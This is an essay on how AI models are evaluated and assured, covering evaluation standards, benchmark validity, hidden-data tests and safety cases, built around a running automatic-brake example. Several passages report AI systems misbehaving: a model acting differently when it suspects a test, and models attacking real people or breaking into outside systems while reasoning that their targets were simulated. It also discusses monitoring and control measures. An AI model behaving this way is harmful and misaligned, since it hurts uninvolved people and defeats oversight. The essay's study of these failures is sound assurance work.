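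Anthropic used interpretability in this way when it audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

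cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The omission makes the audit's other results hard to use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, a rate of 1%. If it suspected a test in 430 of them and all 10 cases occurred in the other 570, its rate when it suspected nothing was 1.8%. If the cases were spread evenly, the suspicion probably mattered little. Even a breakdown like this would not settle the question, because the situations that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. A better experiment would weaken the internal pattern associated with being tested, run the same situations again and compare the results.

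An AISI investigation shows why a model's own explanations are not enough. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and studied what the model did and how it reasoned.

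Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. An auditor who relied only on the written reasoning could have attributed the attacks to an honest mistake about whether the targets were real.

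Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This seems right, since a model whose reasoning wrongly treats its victims as simulated is dangerous whether or not that reasoning is sincere. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when the model suspects a test.

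### How much a clean audit shows

If an analyst finds a suspicious pattern, further experiments can confirm or refute it. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because analysts rarely find patterns they weren't looking for. For example, a probe for reflective clothing will not reveal that the brake has trouble with wheelchairs.

The value of a clean audit result depends on how often the audit catches real faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and the audit detects 60% of such faults without raising false alarms. It will clear 940 models, of which 40 are faulty. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4%. A 95% detection rate would lower it to about 0.6%.

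Planted flaws can give a rough estimate of the detection rate, but the estimate may become outdated. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, academia and non-profits to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release. If they do, a detection rate measured on this year's models will be too high for next year's.

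After an update, a computer can try to prove the same properties for the brake's new weights. But an analyst would have to look for the reflective-clothing pattern again, because the new model may represent it in different units or not use it at all.

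## Standards for evaluation: fixing the method and leaving the model open

A finding about one model is more useful to a buyer or regulator who can compare it with findings about others. Suppose two laboratories test the same automatic brake on the same 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. One counts a detection if the model finds the pedestrian at any time before impact, and reports 8 misses. The other counts a detection only if the car still has room to stop, and reports 30. The brake meets its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 at the first laboratory and fails at the second.

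An evaluation standard would make the laboratories use one definition, or at least publish the one they used. Developers could still build models however they liked, but everyone would examine them the same way. Each new model would still need testing, but the results would be easier to repeat and compare.

### Two guides for evaluators

NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a benchmark and scores the answers, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

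In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a second guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Its guide builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators, who work independently of the developer. Both guides are voluntary.

Suppose a hospital hires such an evaluator to help it choose a language model that will answer pharmacists' questions. The main steps would look like this:

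| Step | What the evaluator decides | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Why to run the evaluation | To choose between two models |
| Construct | What to measure and what to leave out | Spotting dangerous interactions between two drugs, but not calculating doses |
| Benchmark | Which existing test fits | One with questions like the pharmacists' own and unpublished answers |
| Protocol | How to ask the questions and score the answers | The same scoring rules for both models, with several attempts per question |
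| Elicitation | Which prompts and settings bring out the model's ability | Try out prompts on some questions and report results on others |
| Debugging | Whether something besides ability affected the score | Read failed answers for refusals and formatting errors |
| Reporting | What readers need to interpret and repeat the test | Model version, provider, settings and margin of error |

None of these steps includes a pass mark. The hospital still has to decide how many missed interactions it can accept, just as a manufacturer following EN 18286 sets its own limits.

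### Whether a test measures the right thing

The second step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Suppose all the brake's test images with pedestrians came from one camera and all the empty streets from another. A model could score 100% by recognising the camera. The laboratory could repeat the test, get the same score every time and calculate a narrow margin of error, but the score would not measure how well the model detects pedestrians.

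This mistake is easier to make with language-model benchmarks because they often measure abstract qualities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if a model can't get it another way, such as by remembering the answers.

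Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

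Some of the trouble comes from choosing questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles harder numbers. The review also involved a good deal of judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are rough. They also describe benchmarks from before 2025.

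If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and that order should differ from the one a reasoning benchmark produces. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability did.

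Models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a question-answering test for social bias, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. A model can lose marks on such questions by misreading them, whether or not it relies on stereotypes. This matters directly to buyers because, as Desai and colleagues add, recent commercial releases often report no other bias benchmark. An evaluator could therefore follow every step of a protocol and publish a precise, reproducible figure for "bias" that mostly reflects how well the model reasons.

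Weak agreement between two benchmarks is a reason to read their questions, which the network also advises evaluators to do before they choose a test. It does not prove that either benchmark is invalid, because each may validly measure a different kind of bias.

### Bringing out what a model can do

A model may fail a test because the evaluator prompted it poorly. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until the score reflects the ability being evaluated. Tailoring prompts to each model makes scores harder to compare, but identical prompts may favour the model they happen to suit. The network's guide resolves this conflict by separating prompting from scoring. Evaluators should always score answers by the same rules, but how strictly they standardise prompts depends on what they want to learn.

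Adjusting prompts can also inflate a score, for the same reason that repeatedly fixing the brake against one test suite does. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% to be used once, for the final result.

This protection makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final test, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for all 200. An 11-point margin may be too wide to choose between the hospital's two models. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. With a small benchmark, the evaluator might do better to tune less.

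How an evaluation combines repeated attempts can change the result even more. One common metric, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt, but 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) with five. The higher figure suits a study of whether criminals could use a model to write working malware, because they can test each attempt and try again. The hospital needs the lower figure because a pharmacist will usually ask only once.

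Even the model's name may not identify what is being tested, because different companies may run the same model with materially different capabilities. One may, for instance, store the weights less precisely to save money. To catch this, the guide tells evaluators to check that results on the exploratory questions are broadly consistent with published scores, but five questions are far too few. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still answer at least four of five correctly about a third of the time. Comparing results to the developer's own scores can also introduce bias, because evaluators who get a lower score will look for a mistake, while those who get the expected score may not.

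Evaluators should start with small runs, keep complete logs, and read transcripts as well as average scores. They should also check whether models cheat or mention being tested. If another language model grades the answers, they should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. These process rules apply to the evaluator rather than the developer.

### What the guides leave out

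The network's guide covers existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities (what a model can do). It excludes building new evaluations, interpreting the results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), agents, and propensities (what a model tends to do). A test within the guide's scope might show that a model can find a security hole, but not whether it would exploit one without permission.

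Leaving out agents is a serious gap in 2026, because so many products now act on a user's behalf. NIST's draft covers agent systems, and the network refers readers to it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guides. How to test whole systems is also unsettled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after an earlier meeting, members agreed that evaluators should test them but did not agree on how.

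Commenters on NIST's draft also asked for more. Princeton University researchers argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. For the hospital, this would mean testing whether a model gives the same warning each time a pharmacist asks about the same two drugs. Civil rights and civil society groups, in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), welcomed the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can read only those their senders released.

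NIST has since begun to fill another gap with a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. An uplift study measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. A benchmark cannot measure this, because users may fail to get or apply an answer that the model can give.

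Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 100 people attempt a laboratory task with a model and 30 succeed, while 20 of another 100 succeed using only a search engine. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the study hasn't shown that the model helps. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 16. By the time the evaluator has recruited and trained 800 people, the developer may have released another model.

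International standards bodies are developing broader rules for testing AI in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Part 2, an overview of AI testing, appeared in 2025 as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Other parts, including one on red-teaming, were still in preparation then. NIST has also outlined a possible standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The outline distinguishes what testers cannot check even in principle from what they could check in theory but not in practice. For example, testing the brake on 30 million encounters is possible only in theory.

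### Does a fixed method freeze the field?

Critics can object that a standard method will be out of date soon after publication. NIST's draft is already ten months old, and several generations of models have come out since. A benchmark that separates models well in January may be saturated by December, but a regulator or large customer may still require it.

The objection is strongest against standards that prescribe particular questions. The two guides mostly prescribe steps, such as defining the construct and keeping the final questions separate, which should remain useful after the questions change. When a benchmark changes, evaluators can run both versions once on the same models. If a model scores 90% on the old version and 70% on the new one, the 20-point difference comes from the test. Without that comparison, a reader might take the next model's lower score to mean that the model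 was worse.

A related objection is that standard methods favour what is easy to score, and the evidence supports it. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score. The network itself warns that automation pushes evaluators towards constructs that machines can score, and asks them to justify any use of automated grading. In the hospital's case, a computer can easily check whether a model names the right interaction. It is harder to check whether the warning is clear enough for a tired pharmacist on a night shift, so a purely automated evaluation might leave that out.

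Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes a more flexible method. It describes four stages through which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives, combining several kinds of test. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, says the organisation should ask whether it learned what it needed to know from the evaluation, rather than try to show that the system "passed", because a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence.

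This deals with both objections but gives up much of the comparability that made a standard attractive. Two hospitals that design their own assessments may learn more about their own pharmacists' needs but be unable to compare results. A workable compromise is to require a small common test with fixed scoring rules and let each organisation add tests for its own use. The common test would show which model did better under the same conditions, and the local tests would show whether that model was good enough for the organisation's needs.

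### Tests on hidden data

A stronger kind of standard has a neutral party run the test. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, the programme announced in July that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Outside researchers contribute the data, and NIST (2026) invites developers in its road map to submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data.

The programme began with three tests: reading measurements from quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), checking genetic variants in an image of part of the genome, and deciding whether video frames show a public safety event. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, an example that shows the format of a result rather than the state of the technology. Its average error rate on the genetic test was 56%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 57%. A program that always gave the same answer would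 have an average error rate of 50%, since it would be wrong about all the cases of one kind and none of the other.

Hidden data makes it much harder to train on the answers, but a company could still submit 20 versions of a model and keep the luckiest, as the brake's manufacturer could with its 20 candidates. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the programme posts results for all submitted systems, so a buyer could see the other 19. This is an advantage over a manufacturer's private tests, where failed attempts may never become public.

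NIST's *FAQs* tell readers not to expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, at least while the programme covers so few, and not to treat a report as an endorsement. Participation is also voluntary, so a company with a weak model can stay away. The road map describes eventually having hundreds of tests, but gives no dates.

### Requirements written as datasets

Some engineers would go further and make the test dataset part of the requirement. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, propose turning abstract demands such as "fairness" into datasets and calculations that a computer can use to test a system after every change. One team defines the requirement, and another collects separate data for development and evaluation. The engineers who build the system never see the evaluation data. A verification team holds it and reports results while revealing as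 little as possible about its contents.

The brake's requirement, "misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians on rainy nights", could be tested on 2,000 hidden rainy-night encounters, with at most 29 misses allowed. A brake exactly at the 2% limit would pass less than 5% of the time. Model A, which misses 1% of pedestrians in those conditions, would pass about 98% of the time. Model B, which misses 3%, would almost never pass.

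The proposal also addresses a weakness of process standards. McGregor and Hostetler observe that teams often set numerical targets after they know what their system can achieve, and then find it hard to judge objectively what would be acceptable. Writing the test before building the model makes it harder to adjust the target to fit the result.

Collecting the data is a problem, however, because the most realistic data come from a product in use, and the developer shouldn't release the product until it has passed. McGregor and Hostetler call this the data paradox. They suggest starting with substitute data and a narrow operating domain, then expanding both. The brake's manufacturer might first enable the brake only in the cities where the company has filmed, record there, and use the recordings to test the brake for other places. Someone also has to maintain the data as the world changes,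 for instance by adding images from each new camera.

McGregor and Hostetler promise faster deployment, better products and lower risk. They support this mainly with stories about two invented companies, one that follows their advice and one that doesn't, so the size of these benefits is unknown. A larger problem is that anything missing from the dataset is also missing from the requirement. If the official test had too few rainy nights, a manufacturer could comply and still sell a brake that fails to stop for too many pedestrians. A written requirement should therefore state the product's purpose and the real conditions it will face, and the dataset should be one way to check it. Critics can then point out where the dataset falls short of the requirement.

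### Who checks the evaluator

Secret tests require trust in whoever runs them. McGregor and Hostetler want "evaluation authorities" modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894. In their example, a company pays its auditor a premium to have the auditor become the authority for the whole market, and the company gains a lead over its competitors by being first. This arrangement might get a standard started, but it also gives one competitor influence over the test that all the others must pass.

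Accreditation is the usual remedy in other fields. An independent body checks a laboratory's competence and impartiality, commonly against ISO/IEC 17025, and re-inspects it periodically. An accreditor for AI evaluators could check whether they keep final questions separate, whether they validate automated graders, and who pays them. It could also give several laboratories the same model and investigate if their results differed by more than chance would explain, as with the two laboratories that counted the brake's misses differently.

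Accreditation would not make a poor benchmark valid. Ten accredited laboratories could all agree on a model's BBQ-accuracy score and mistake it for a measure of bias. Publishing methods lets outsiders find such errors, but evaluators have good reasons to keep some details private. In a summary of work by the network's members, UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal to be as transparent as possible about purpose and method while withholding dangerous details and anything that would contaminate the test.

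### When the test environment is not what it seems

An evaluator also has to check that the test takes place under the conditions the report describes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

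Documentation cannot establish that the environment for such a test is closed, even if the protocol states the objective, tasks and scoring rules and every log contains the word "simulated". A model with an unnoticed connection can look up answers online, which also affects what its score means. The network's guide recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential, but evaluators still need to check that it has been disabled.

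The isolation of a test environment is much easier to check than the behaviour of a model. "No connection to the outside" is a complete written requirement, and ordinary software settings enforce it. Before each run, a program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address that the evaluator controls. If the connection succeeds, the evaluator stops the test. Repeating the attempt during the run would catch a setting that someone changed later. The evaluator can also check the alarm by making a forbidden connection on purpose and seeing whether anybody notices.

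The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since published voluntary advice on these incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include validating the monitors and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident. An accreditor could ask a laboratory for records of both checks. Process standards work well here because each network setting, unlike a model's weights, has a correct value that an inspector can look up.

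## Safety cases: combining evidence from every level

The brake's manufacturer might have a certificate for its dataset, a certified quality management system, good test results and a mathematical proof about its controller, and still not know whether the brake is safe enough to sell. Different specialists produced these documents to answer their own questions. A safety case starts with a claim about the safety of the car on the road and works back to the evidence needed for each part of that claim. Developers can choose how to build the system, but they must justify the claim that it is safe.

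### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the brake misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

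A test report of 3,000 encounters without a miss supports the claim only if the encounters were a fair sample of those on the road, the labels were correct, and the cars contain the weights that the laboratory tested. Each of these conditions is itself a claim that needs evidence. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and write their assumptions beside the claims that depend on them.

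A critic can then look for defeaters, which are facts that would break the argument even if all the evidence is genuine. For example, the report of 3,000 clean encounters may be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence if the same pedestrians appear in the training images.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

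1. **Scope.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. If the car also has radar, the camera model may carry less of the burden.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness, such as finding people whatever their pose.
3. **Data.** It specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
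4. **Learning.** It trains a model and checks it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that had no influence on training, or formally verifies some of its properties.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model in the system and tests the two together.

Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument, for which AMLAS provides a template. The team may have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data if the model fails verification.

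The second stage links the model's errors to harm. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, although both errors lower a plain accuracy score by the same amount. A team that starts from hazards would set a stricter limit on the second error.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. This is an explicit assumption in the template, and the wider safety case has to justify it. If the brake's manufacturer never thought to set a limit for rainy nights, it could complete all six stages without discovering the omission. The method also deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits the brake much better than a language model.

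Japan's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from the research institute AIST, assigns separate quality goals to the data, the model, the software and the operation of the system. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to present a good dataset as proof of a good model. A safety case adds the reason for each goal by linking it to something that could go wrong on the road.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

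In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS from beginning to end and published the code, the data and the whole safety argument. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does.

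The team added the monitor to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. It considered missed pedestrians the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, whereas the driver can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes by itself.

The operating domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Even for this tiny domain, the safety case needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

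The requirements include identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from a worked example in AMLAS and then checked in trials that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, so they show that SMIRK meets the target without showing why the target is high enough.

For data, the team simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It used different simulated people in each dataset. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. Engineers who had no part in developing the model ran the final tests, with these results:

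| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved that problem but increased the number of missed pedestrians almost eighteenfold. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements, but they apply a looser limit in their results than in their written requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image runs, while the results use a limit of 3%. The component's rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but fails the written requirement.

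The average also hides a problem with one of the three people. The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where he appears in roughly 29,000 images, so SMIRK's recognition component missed him in about 9% of them. That would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each person separately. The monitor probably rejected him because he looked unlike the people in the training data, which is a serious flaw in a device that has to recognise people it has not seen before. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so a single mistaken rejection could prevent the car from braking.

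The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenes with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all of them but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed at impact. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for any of the simple shapes.

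Borg and colleagues list many gaps. The simulator contains little that could be mistaken for a pedestrian, all its pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the monitor is too unreliable to use within 10 metres. The network missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, and adding the monitor raised this to 22%. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The evidence therefore supports a claim about a simulated car on an almost empty road, and even there the results for the construction worker give reason for doubt. Readers can find these two limits and calculate one person's miss rate only because the team published so much. A certificate stating that SMIRK had passed would have hidden both limits.

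### A claim tree for the brake

The manufacturer in the running example wants to install model A, which does better than model B on rainy nights. The main claim in its safety case could be that "on the roads and in the weather it is meant for, the brake fails to stop for at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and at most 1 in 50 on rainy nights." Six other claims would support this one.

| Supporting claim | Level | Evidence | Possible defeater |
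|---|---|---|---|
| The limits are strict enough | System | Accident records and a study of hazards | Most misses involve wheelchair users |
| The test encounters resemble those on the road | Data | A comparison with independent traffic and weather records | Night rain makes up 4% of real encounters, not 2% |
| Model A detects enough pedestrians | Model | At most 83 misses in 100,000 encounters, and at most 29 in the 2,000 on rainy nights | The labellers overlooked the same people as the model |
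| Every car contains model A | Software and process | Version records and a check of the installed weights | One factory installs model B |
| The car stops in time after a detection | System | A proof about the controller and trials on a wet track | The controller reacts half a second late |
| The manufacturer will notice new faults and repair them | Software and process | Incident records and a named person with a budget | Nobody reads the drivers' reports |

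The numbers in the third row keep the risk of accepting a model that is exactly at either limit below 5%. Model A, with about 69 expected misses, would very probably pass, but model B would fail on the rainy nights.

Meeting the limit for detection does not establish the main claim, because all the components share one allowance of 100 failures per 100,000 encounters. Suppose model A makes 69 misses in the test. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be as high as 84 per 100,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). If the controller brakes too late in another 25 encounters, the total could reach 109. The best estimate, 69 + 25 = 94, is within the allowance, but the manufacturer has not shown with the confidence it promised that the brake is safe enough. It could test more encounters to reduce the uncertainty, or make the controller faster.

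The tree also shows which claims depend on others. The test of model A means little if the test encounters don't resemble those on the road. Neither more of the same encounters nor good records about the installed weights can make up for this. If any of the first five claims fails, the main claim loses its support. The sixth keeps the argument valid as roads and vehicles change.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

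A general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions like "the roads and the weather it is meant for". Its developer can make a narrower claim about one stage of the model's life, such as "training this model will not cause serious harm outside the company". The developer could support that claim by showing that the model is not capable of causing serious harm, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it would not try.

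These arguments need different evidence. Tests of what a model can do may show that it is too weak to cause a certain harm, but that argument no longer holds when a stronger model arrives. Safeguards are partly ordinary software, so engineers can inspect and try to break them. The hardest argument to support is that a model would not try to cause harm, since it may behave well only because it recognises a test.

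OpenAI has started to use this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

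By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

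An inspector could check both of these safeguards fairly easily. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If monitoring takes an hour to reveal a problem, the model could cause harm for an hour and 35 seconds. A useful safety case would need a claim about how quickly the company notices a problem, with evidence from drills in which staff don't know when the problem will occur.

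### When outsiders see only part of the evidence

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

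METR thus accepted the conclusion but little of the support for it. Capabilities are growing quickly, so a conclusion that depends on a model being weak can become false with the next release, even if the safeguards and training are as good as before. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose a company's monitoring caught 19 of 20 published incidents but only 4 of 10 withheld ones. The public would calculate a detection rate of 95%, but the rate for all 30 incidents would be 77%. Every published figure would be true, and the company might have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its security.

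When part of a safety case is secret, readers can check whether its conclusion follows from its claims, but not whether the published evidence is typical of the rest. A reviewer with fuller access can help by stating which claims the hidden evidence concerns and whether it strengthens or weakens them. METR did this for monitoring without publishing the examples. But if the company decides what the reviewer sees, the reviewer may not know whether that evidence is typical either.

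OpenAI is also trying out closer access for outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which all affect how far the public can trust the assessors' conclusions. Their reports will be most useful if they also list what the assessors asked for and did not get.

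### Rating each stage of a system's life

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University, combines evidence through ratings. The outside team can grade a stage's process or results "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". The criteria at each stage carry equal weight. The team can also state in its final report that it had inadequate access to judge the system, so a company that hides its records cannot get a favourable grade by default.

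The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and asked six experts for their opinion of the method.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though they had little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

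These trials tested only half of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not test the grading of results on real evidence. They also interviewed no one who needed housing, although the method includes affected people. The experts generally found the method clear, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

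Ratings like these could help someone writing a safety case find weak evidence, but they don't show how much a weakness matters. User consultation graded "basic" might be harmless for the brake's image model but do serious harm in a housing tool. The claim tree shows which conclusions depend on the poorly rated work, and therefore how much the weakness matters.

### Objections and replies

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. SMIRK shows that openness alone does not prevent this. Reviewers from the project's partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and an independent team ran the final tests, yet the published case contains two different limits for the same measure. It also includes a detailed analysis of the results for children but not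 of those for the construction worker.

The best remedy for this bias is to have someone else try to defeat the argument. The manufacturer could pay a second team for each valid defeater it finds, and set the limits before either team sees a result. Listing the defeaters in the safety case would also show outside readers where to start checking it. None of this removes the bias, but a biased argument is still easier to challenge than an unexplained verdict because readers can see its steps.

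It also helps if someone has to answer for the safety case's argument. The companies working on SMIRK were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the records of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues admit that this compromise threatens the validity of their work. A manufacturer selling a real brake should not be allowed to remove those records.

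Cost is a stronger objection. SMIRK came out of a two-year project, and its safety case covers one component on an almost empty road. A safety case for a city taxi would be far larger, and a small company might not be able to afford it.

Much of the work is reusable, however. If the brake's manufacturer retrains its model, it must repeat the model tests and check any new data, but the proof about the controller and most of the process evidence remain valid. The tree shows which parts an update affects, so the manufacturer knows what to redo. Regulators can also require full safety cases only where failure would be serious. Starting early saves money too. The Carnegie Mellon researchers concluded that outside questions at the planning stage could have spared the firm a costlier failure with its tagging tool.

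The hardest objection is about confidence. Suppose the manufacturer is 95% sure of each of its six supporting claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six claims are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Depending on how the errors are related, that chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. In practice, the manufacturer would not have six reliable percentages. It can calculate one for the model's miss rate, but a figure for "the limits are strict enough" would mostly be somebody's opinion.

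A manufacturer that gave up the safety case and relied on a test score alone would face the same uncertainty, because it would still depend on the same six claims without having written them down. It makes sense to calculate confidence where a sample supports it, and elsewhere to state the assumption, the reasons for it and what would show it to be wrong. A regulator can then decide whether the weakest claim is strong enough for the harm at stake. For the brake, the weakest claim is probably that the limits are strict enough, which more test images could not settle.
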